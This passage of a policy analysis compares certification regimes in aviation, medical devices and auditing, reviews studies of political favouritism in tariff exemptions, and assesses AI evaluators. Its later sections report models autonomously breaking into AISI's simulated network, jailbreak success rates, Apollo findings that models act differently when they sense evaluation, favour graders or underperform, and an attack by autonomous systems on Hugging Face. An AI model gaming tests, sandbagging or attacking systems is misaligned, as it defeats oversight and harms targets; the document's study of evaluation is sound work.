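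The reforms have not solved the problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The next month an expert review that Congress had ordered before the accident made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with ODA members, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. In mid-2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general's office still listed two of the office's own 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on modified designs.

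Delegation has grown again. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which the agency had taken over in 2019. Two months later, the business aviation association NBAA (2025) reported that the FAA had extended ODA to some certification of pilots and other aviation staff. If 346 deaths in the MAX crashes did not persuade the United States to bring this work back into government, Congress should probably not treat private AI evaluators as temporary. Anthropic's hope that an agency will eventually replace them may be optimistic.

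### The FDA's outside reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much smaller programme. Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 1997 law lets makers of eligible devices, mostly lower-risk ones, hire an accredited private organisation to do the main review. The reviewer sends the file and a recommendation to the FDA, which has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

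The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* gives these results by fiscal year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 | 43 |
| Average days from reviewer's receipt to final decision | 158 | 149 | 141 | 106 |
| Median days | 109 | 126 | 116 | 80 |
| FDA decisions within 30 days | 87% | 84% | 71% | 90% |

The 2026 figures look better than they are because they cover only the 28 submissions already decided, and slow cases finish last. For comparison, the FDA's agreed goal for the average ordinary 510(k) was 128 days in 2023 and 112 days from 2025. The externally reviewed and ordinary submissions involve different devices, but outside review does not appear to have made the process dramatically faster. Most of the time passed before the file reached the FDA, while outside reviewers examined it and manufacturers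 corrected its faults.

The quality figures are harder to interpret. Over the whole period, outside reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 cases they finished. The FDA cleared 203 and rejected nine. The other 21 ended without either result, usually because the manufacturer withdrew. The FDA also had to make about one request for more information for every four submissions.

A private reviewer can send a weak file back to the manufacturer until it is good enough, and hopeless applications may never reach the FDA, so never recommending rejection doesn't prove that a reviewer is lax. The nine rejections show that the FDA's own check catches some cases, and anyone licensing AI evaluators should keep a similar check. None of these figures measures whether the devices later harmed patients.

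Manufacturers have shown little interest in outside review. The unofficial 510k Database's *Third-Party Review* counts 3,434 outside reviews among 166,200 submissions since 1980, or about 2 per cent. That period includes many years before the programme existed, but recent use has also been low, at 54 to 68 submissions a year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the nine reviewers listed by the FDA handled 244 of the 255 submissions accepted since October 2022.

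One likely reason is that a manufacturer has to pay the reviewer and still wait for the FDA. This is a general problem with private testing. If the government checks the work carefully, clients save little time, and if it doesn't, a lenient reviewer can do more damage. The FRONTIER Act would at least guarantee some demand by making evaluation compulsory for the largest developers.

### Europe's notified bodies

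European device regulation gives private certifiers more power. Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved. For most devices, no government agency makes a separate decision. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time regulators withdrew them in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

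TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV made eight visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never tested an implant or examined the business records. A surprise visit or comparing silicone purchases with implants sold might have exposed the fraud.

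TÜV may therefore have done roughly what the rules required. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, noted that the ruling left liability to national courts, which then disagreed. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 decisions in the company's favour in Germany. In France, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to compensate victims, an appeal court overturned the order in 2015, and the highest civil court sent the case back for retrial in 2018. A Paris court then upheld a finding of negligence in 2021, according to the press report *Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling*, though TÜV stressed that the court had also dismissed many plaintiffs'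 claims. The highest civil court was still ruling on conflicting appeal judgments in 2023, 13 years after the implants were withdrawn.

Critics of the FRONTIER Act's immunity for evaluators can point to PIP's victims, who would have had even less chance of compensation under such a rule. But the case suggests that lawsuits are a slow and unpredictable way to keep certifiers honest. Inspection rules would probably have worked better. AI evaluators need the power to arrive unannounced, test the model customers use and compare the developer's statements with its internal records.

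Mezher (2017) observed in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. The new regulation, adopted in 2017, requires a surprise inspection at least once every five years, with tests of samples. National and EU experts jointly vet each notified body, and existing bodies had to reapply under the stricter standard.

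This improved supervision of the certifiers but caused a long queue. The regulation applied from May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. Governments feared that hospitals would lose essential devices, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

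Congress could easily repeat this sequence with AI. If a law required an evaluation before every release, and few evaluators could meet licence conditions as strict as the FRONTIER Act's, Congress would face strong pressure to weaken or postpone the standard. Europe could leave older devices on sale while it caught up, but a similar measure would not help AI developers waiting to release new models.

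### Public inspection of financial auditors

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, which had mostly reviewed one another until then. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

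Auditing is perhaps the existing system closest to licensed private AI evaluators under government inspection. It also has the best evidence that inspection works, though that evidence is indirect because researchers can seldom judge an audit's quality from the published accounts alone.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of the companies' home countries refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no such gap between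 the two groups before inspections began.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies that the new system reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. Neither study directly counts frauds prevented, but both suggest that public inspection improves private checks even when the client still pays, which is encouraging for the FRONTIER Act's design.

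Despite this improvement, the board's inspectors found in 2023 that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected. The figure fell to 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the typical audit is probably better than this, but these rates are high after two decades of inspection.

Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. A former board employee whom KPMG had hired and others still working at the board helped them. KPMG staff then revised their work on some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A re-check of an AI evaluation would be equally easy to defeat if the evaluator knew in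 advance which report the government would choose.

### Comparing the four systems

| | Speed | Where the expertise is | Independence from industry | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA with delegation | About five years for the 737 MAX | Mostly in the manufacturer | Weak: the manufacturer employs most of the people making findings | Congress pushed for speed, and the president appoints the agency's head |
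| FDA outside reviewers | 141 to 158 days on average in 2023–2025 | Shared by reviewers and the FDA | Moderate: the manufacturer pays, but the FDA decides | The same as for the FDA's other decisions |
| EU notified bodies | Often more than a year since the reforms | Mostly in private bodies | Moderate since the reforms: the manufacturer still pays and chooses | Low in single cases, high when governments set deadlines |
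| Inspected auditors | No wait for the inspection, which follows the audit | Mostly in audit firms | Moderate: the client pays, but a public board inspects | The SEC appoints the board and can remove its members |

Private testers do not reliably make approval faster. Speed depends on how many qualified testers there are and whether officials repeat their work. In auditing, regulators avoid this delay by inspecting the auditors afterwards. That is acceptable for accounts, which a company can restate, but it is a poor way to catch a model that could help start a pandemic.

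The four records are more consistent on expertise. Companies and private testers hold most of the detailed knowledge, and the regulator learns what the law obliges them to disclose. The FAA had capable engineers but lacked crucial information about MCAS. Hiring more scientists for CAISI would not fix that problem unless developers also had to disclose bad results promptly.

None of the four systems assigns testers at random or pays them from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Their failures are therefore better evidence about testers whom the client employs or chooses than about private testing in general. A better-designed system might avoid many of these failures, though a queue like Europe's would probably remain a danger.

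These cases teach less about politics. In the MAX case, pressure from Congress and the industry pushed officials towards leniency, but the inquiries did not uncover a plan to punish a company for its political views. The audit board's history is more worrying. The SEC removed the board's chairman in June 2021, a few months after a new president took office, and the board's next head left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The AI regulator that the White House considered in July 2026 would have reported to the SEC, so it would have been exposed to the same pressure.

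No industry has run a public regulator and licensed private evaluators on the same products at the same time, so these records can't establish which design is safer. Medical devices come closest, because companies sell many of the same ones in Europe and the United States. Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new high-risk devices. Of those that Europe approved first, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those that the United States approved first. The lower rate under the public regulator, the FDA, may be due to its standard rather than to who applied it, because the FDA also demanded stronger evidence that such devices worked. Companies also chose where to apply first, and may have taken their riskier devices to Europe.

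Judging certifiers by their famous failures can also be misleading. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines carried billions of passengers and had one passenger death, while manufacturers' employees made most of the certification findings. Those employees and the FAA had learned what to test for from decades of crash investigations. AI evaluators have much less experience of this kind.

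## Statistical studies of political favouritism in official approvals

The failures in aviation, medical devices and auditing revealed little about whether officials punish political opponents. Economists have looked for such punishment in decisions that officials make by the thousand, such as whether to grant tariff exemptions.

### Tariff exemptions for Chinese goods

In July 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), part of the president's executive office, let companies apply for exemptions for particular products. It said it would consider whether a product was available outside China, whether the tariff would do severe economic harm to US interests, and whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial programmes such as "Made in China 2025".

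Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political donations also affected approvals. Of roughly 53,000 applications, they kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data. Officials approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 per cent. The researchers added up donations from each company's political action committee (PAC), which collects money from staff and passes it to candidates. They counted only the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so companies could hardly have donated to win an exemption. They divided each total by the company's assets, so that companies wouldn't look more political just because they were big.

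| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Spending on lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

These effects are large relative to the average approval chance of 14.6 per cent. For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation of giving is about $60,000 to Republicans or $17,500 to Democrats. Per dollar, giving to the opposition lowered a company's chance of approval roughly three times as much as giving to the president's party raised it. Fotak and colleagues estimate that officials would have approved 928 applications, not 1,022, if political spending had made no difference. The net difference of 94 understates the distortion, because some companies lost approvals while others gained them. An approval added about $51 million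 to the median applicant's market value.

The researchers controlled for company size, profitability, research spending, capital spending, industry, product category, the round of tariffs and USTR's own criteria. They also tested several innocent explanations, such as that officials were protecting Republican states from Chinese retaliation, industries that usually give to Republicans, or companies with many employees. The donation results held in all these tests, but the lobbying result lost statistical significance when they compared companies within the same state. The donation results also held when they looked only at cases where several companies had applied for the same product code and received different answers.

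The paper's regression shows officials almost never exempting products on the "Made in China 2025" list, which contradicts its summary of the data, where such products make up 62 per cent of approvals. The donation results are much the same with or without the variable for that list, so the error probably doesn't overturn them. The study also covers only one administration. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were only then obtaining data on the few exemptions that the Biden administration had processed.

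Each exemption applied to every importer of the product, so a Democratic donor could use one that a Republican donor had won. This made exemptions an imprecise way to reward political allies. An order against an AI model affects one developer, so an official with a grudge could use it much more precisely.

### Inside the process

*U.S.-China Trade* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, examined USTR's procedures, not donations, but it helps explain how favouritism could have gone unnoticed. USTR never defined "severe economic harm", the most common ground for refusal, and no single factor was decisive. A first reviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes on an application and a second spent 7.5 to 15. USTR's general counsel then made a recommendation, which the Trade Representative never changed.

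The auditors read 12 exemption files closely. The general counsel had left the comment box empty in all of them, including one where the counsel recommended approval after the previous reviewer had recommended refusal. USTR's rules didn't require a reason. Twelve files are too few to generalise from, and the unexplained reversal may have been sensible, but nobody reading the file later could tell whether it was.

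USTR also told companies why it had refused them but not why it had approved others. A company that suspected bias therefore could not compare the reasons for its refusal with the reasons for other companies' approvals.

### A process with no donor effect

The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs, also from 2018. Fotak and colleagues applied the same method to 14,671 of these requests and found no link between donations or lobbying and approval. They attribute this to greater openness and oversight, since the department published requests and invited objections from US producers, and an inspector general monitored the process.

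This result doesn't establish that fairly ordinary procedural rules can remove favouritism. The department approved about 89 per cent of the exemption requests in the sample, which left officials few favours to hand out. The two processes also covered different goods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of oversight.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies, and found no official record of what was said. Officials had reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although the rules allowed no appeals. They had also changed a screening criterion within days of hearing from an objector, apparently without other companies knowing. The office's full audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232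 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), tested 115 contested requests. In 47 of them, officials had recommended refusal even though the objector's required information was missing or incomplete.

Most of these complaints involve objectors, but Fotak and colleagues measured the donations of applicants. A producer with friends in the department could have blocked a competitor's imports without affecting the study's result. The Bureau of Industry and Security ran this process. It also handled the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which also followed a complaint from another company.

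Before 2018, Congress suspended tariffs through bills that a single dissenting vote could stop. Fotak and colleagues think that needing support from both parties made partisan favours harder. But Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied suspension bills from 1999 to 2006 and found that opposition from competing firms affected the outcome even after they accounted for lobbying money. A rule that protects companies from favouritism by the president's party can therefore still leave them vulnerable to opposition from their rivals.

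Tariff exemptions came into dispute again in February 2026, when two Democratic senators wrote to the Trade Representative and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about what they called a closed-door process, according to NPR's *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Dems say* (2026). This is an allegation by political opponents, and nobody has yet tested it as Fotak and colleagues tested the earlier rounds of exemptions.

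### Merger reviews

Favouritism can also come through Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission review large US mergers, and the House and Senate Judiciary committees oversee both agencies. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, found that companies based in the districts of powerful members of those committees received more favourable reviews.

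Their method deals with differences between companies better than the tariff study does, because it uses changes in who held office that had nothing to do with the companies. If a committee chairman dies or retires, the companies in his district lose an ally, but the merits of their mergers don't change. As a further check, they looked at equally powerful politicians with no authority over the antitrust agencies. An earlier version, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), linked the politicians' motives to lobbying, contributions and earlier business ties.

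This complicates the case for congressional oversight of an AI regulator. The FRONTIER Act would require prompt notice of emergency orders to both Judiciary committees, among others, which should discourage a Secretary from acting on a grudge. But members with a developer in their district would also learn when to call the department on its behalf. Requiring the department to disclose those calls would keep most of the benefit of notice.

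### Donors may have better applications

The main weakness of the donation studies is that nobody assigned donations at random, so a gap in approval rates between Republican and Democratic donors can appear without favouritism. Suppose an honest official approves 25 per cent of applications for parts and 5 per cent of those for finished goods, because parts support American factory jobs. If parts make up 80 per cent of Republican donors' applications and 40 per cent of Democratic donors' applications, the official will approve 21 per cent of applications from Republican donors and 13 per cent from Democratic donors, a gap of eight points.

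Researchers can correct for this difference if the application form records it, as USTR's did, but not for merits that nobody recorded. Some of the categories are also broad. Fotak and colleagues, for example, grouped products by the first two digits of their tariff code, which puts toys, games and sports equipment together. Their test of applications for the same product code helps, but two importers of the same part may still suffer very different harm from a tariff.

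The effect of lobbying is even harder to interpret. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied the same exemptions and found that lobbying on these tariffs improved companies' chances of getting one, mainly for large companies. They think that paying lobbyists worked mostly as a signal that the tariff really hurt the company. They doubt that companies were trading favours with the administration, partly because most of the lobbying went to Congress, which didn't decide the applications. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, estimates that lobbying cut the tariffs' total welfare losses by about 18 per cent by directing exemptions to where they did most good. However, Yan assumes that lobbying carries information and doesn't change officials' political priorities, so the study can't rule out favours.

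The information argument works much less well for donations. USTR could not learn from a company's 2016 cheque to a Democratic senator whether the company could buy its parts in Vietnam in 2019, and it is hard to see why the cheque should have lowered the company's chances of approval. An unrecorded difference between the two parties' donors could still explain the pattern, but it would have to raise the chances of one party's donors and lower those of the other's, even after all the controls. Favouritism is the more likely explanation, but it is not certain.

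### Counting decisions about AI models

These methods need thousands of decisions. Researchers would need about 1,400 in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 3.94 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If five frontier developers each released three models a year, collecting that many decisions would take nearly two centuries.

Political abuse of an AI gate might be much cruder than that and so easier to detect. Suppose officials have made 16 decisions. They blocked one developer in 3 of its 4 and all the others in 2 of 12, or 75 per cent against 17 per cent. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the five blocks had fallen at random. There are 1,820 ways to choose which 4 of the 16 decisions belong to the developer. In 110 of them it gets three of the blocks, and in 5 it gets four, so

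(110 + 5) / 1,820 = 0.063

This misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though the developer's rate is more than four times everyone else's. The result is also fragile:

| The developer | All others | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in 3 of 4 | Blocked in 2 of 12 | 0.063 |
| Blocked in 3 of 4 | Blocked in 1 of 12 | 0.027 |
| Blocked in 6 of 8 | Blocked in 4 of 24 | 0.005 |

A single decision about another company's model moves the result across the threshold, so an official could hide a grudge by blocking one more company.

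The figure of 0.063 also applies only if somebody named the developer in advance. If the others are three developers with four decisions each, and outsiders pick whichever developer did worst, the chance that at least one would do this badly is four times as high, about 25 per cent. The test would also usually miss real bias. If the true chance of a block were one in two for one developer and one in six for the rest, 16 decisions would produce a result below 5 per cent only about 16 per cent of the time.

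Doubling the record gives a much clearer answer, as the bottom row shows, but by then the developer has lost six releases over perhaps two or three years. Even so clear an answer wouldn't prove favouritism, because the developer's models may have been more dangerous. With so few decisions, researchers can't control for that as Fotak and colleagues did. (The claim that Anthropic was singled out in June 2026 rests on a single order, which is hopeless for this purpose.)

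### Reviewing every case

With so few developers and decisions, protection against favouritism has to come from how each case is handled. Having fewer cases leaves more time for each. USTR's reviewers had only minutes per application because there were 53,000, while an AI regulator making 15 decisions a year could have each one examined for weeks.

The regulator should publish reasons when it clears a model as well as when it blocks one. If a senior official overrules the technical staff, the file should record who did it and why. The Commerce Department's inspector general recommended much the same for changes to tariff decisions, and also recommended keeping records of all discussions with interested companies.

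It is at least as important to give models of similar capability the same tests and to write down the thresholds before the results come in. Tests will have to change as models do, which creates an obvious opportunity for abuse. A regulator that tightens a test after a complaint should therefore also run the stricter version on comparable models it has already cleared.

Someone outside the official's chain of command then needs to review each decision, with access to the rivals' confidential files. A useful check would be to give a second technical team the results without the developer's name and see whether it reaches the same decision. This would work less well for tests whose results may let experts recognise the model.

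Statistics could still help detect favouritism in smaller decisions that officials make more often. In June 2026 officials controlled which organisations could use Mythos 5, and reportedly cleared customers for GPT-5.6. A regulator that routinely decided who got access might make hundreds of these decisions a year. If it published the applicants, outcomes and criteria, researchers could check whether donors to the president's party got access sooner, much as Fotak and colleagues did with tariffs.

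## What today's AI evaluators can and cannot establish

Giving rival models the same tests prevents favouritism only if the tests measure the danger officials care about. In 2026 evaluators could show, sometimes very convincingly, that a model was capable of a particular kind of harm, but they were much less able to show that a model was safe.

### Who does the testing

The two main public testers are CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. Both depend on developers for access to models. Associated Press figures imply budgets of about $10 million a year for CAISI and $80 million for AISI. Sexton gives a higher figure for CAISI, $15 million. If five developers each released three models a year, that would be only $1 million per model, even if CAISI spent nothing on its other work. The $100 million that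 Sexton and the America First Policy Institute want would raise the amount to nearly $7 million per model.

Among the private testers, METR and Transluce are nonprofits that evaluate models and investigate incidents. Apollo Research focuses on whether models covertly work against their developers, and Irregular tests models' hacking ability. Money may not be METR's main constraint. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times Sexton's figure for CAISI's annual budget, though donors may spread the payments over several years.

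METR also disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would see unredacted records from the largest developers, which would make it a far more attractive target.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

AISI's tests of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, are about as strong as evidence of a dangerous capability gets. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether a model could break into a well-defended business without human help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. If designers plant a way in, a model's success may only show that it found what they had planted.

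GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI held back at the White House's request in June, failed every time. This makes the other results more convincing, because it suggests that the network was not easy for every recent model. Luck is also unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result, since a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5 per cent of the time.

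Experts had spent five months building the network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI expected it to hold for some time. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with staff watching its systems might have stopped the attack. AISI had also tested only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' later. Officials who blocked GPT-6.2 Astra on this evidence alone could not have known whether an equally capable rival model was still on sale.

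A private evaluator also found a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). But the choice of test can decide whether a model is blocked. A regulator that blocked any model with a success rate above half would have blocked GPT-6 Astra on AISI's test and passed it on Irregular's.

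### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

One clear success in a test for a dangerous capability proves that the model has it. If the model never succeeds, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, don't prove that a skilled criminal couldn't get further with the model.

The same problem affects tests of safeguards. If testers try *n* attacks and none gets through, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below roughly

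3 / *n*

After 300 failed attacks, the safeguards could still let through one attack in 100. If customers made a million attempts, up to 10,000 might succeed. To lower that limit to one in a million, the testers would need three million attacks without a success. Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the testers' attacks as a random sample of what real attackers will do, and real attackers look for methods that nobody has tried. The Fable 5 jailbreak became known within three days of the launch, despite reported government testing.

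Current safeguards are far from that standard. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. This estimate is rough, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts, but it suggests that even a high refusal rate gives little assurance against repeated attempts.

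Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as training goes on. Such a model may behave better for evaluators than for customers, or perform below its ability, which would make a dangerous capability look weaker than it is. This mostly undermines reassuring results, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can.

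A power to block releases on listed grounds suits what evaluators can establish better than a rule that requires proof of safety. An evaluator can show that a model has crossed a named threshold, and the developer can dispute the evidence. But nobody can show that a model has no dangerous capability or that no jailbreak exists, so an official applying an approval rule could always find a respectable reason to refuse a company he disliked. The drawback of listed grounds is that some dangerous models will get through because nobody thought of the right test.

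Timing is another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss harm that happens during internal use and much of what depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Its example is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but a test at release can't prevent harm that has already happened.

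### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The first agreements differed considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
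| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The companies chose the evaluators in all three cases. OpenAI also has to approve individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant their requests for extra access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

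Anthropic's terms look more generous. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but may redact some material, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian article by Syzov (2026), *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first major report was less open than those terms suggest. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and described what was missing, but readers largely had to trust its judgement. The work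 began in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so later reports may contain more.

Even so, METR's access revealed that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one, which the public could not have discovered. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement may still have been defensible.

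OpenAI restricts access to its employees more tightly. If employees contact Apollo's team without the company's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

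Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee with bad news would have to share it more or less in front of their employer. At Boeing, employees who knew some of the most important facts about the 737 MAX never told the regulator.

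Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but harder to defend if the company releases the affected model in the meantime.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing and equipment. The usual complaint that the client pays the evaluator therefore doesn't apply to either of them, but both still need the companies' permission to evaluate their models again. In the earlier model of evaluators' incentives, R would then be the value of future access instead of future business, and pooling fees would not reduce it.

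Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such close ties might have to step aside, but applying the same standard to AI evaluators would worsen the shortage of qualified ones.

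OpenAI's fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, is a harder case. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, access would be a legal right, and the government would receive the evaluator's full report. Transluce's full findings will instead go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is close to the spirit of the bill, but Anthropic applies it to its own evaluators, whereas under the bill an official would apply it.

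### An answer within weeks

Sexton wants an independent evaluation before each launch to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" He concedes that the answer would be "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

Either kind of evaluator could answer part of that question within the 30 days that the June executive order allows. A team can run an existing test such as Zero Energy in days and report whether the model passed a threshold. It can also spend a fixed number of hours attacking the model's safeguards. But it could not build a comparable new test in 30 days, and Zero Energy can measure little further progress beyond the Astra models. An evaluator therefore needs money for new tests well before anyone submits a model.

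Questions about a model's motives, or about how a company uses it internally, take longer to answer. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A permanent team would presumably be quicker the second time because it would already know the company's systems.

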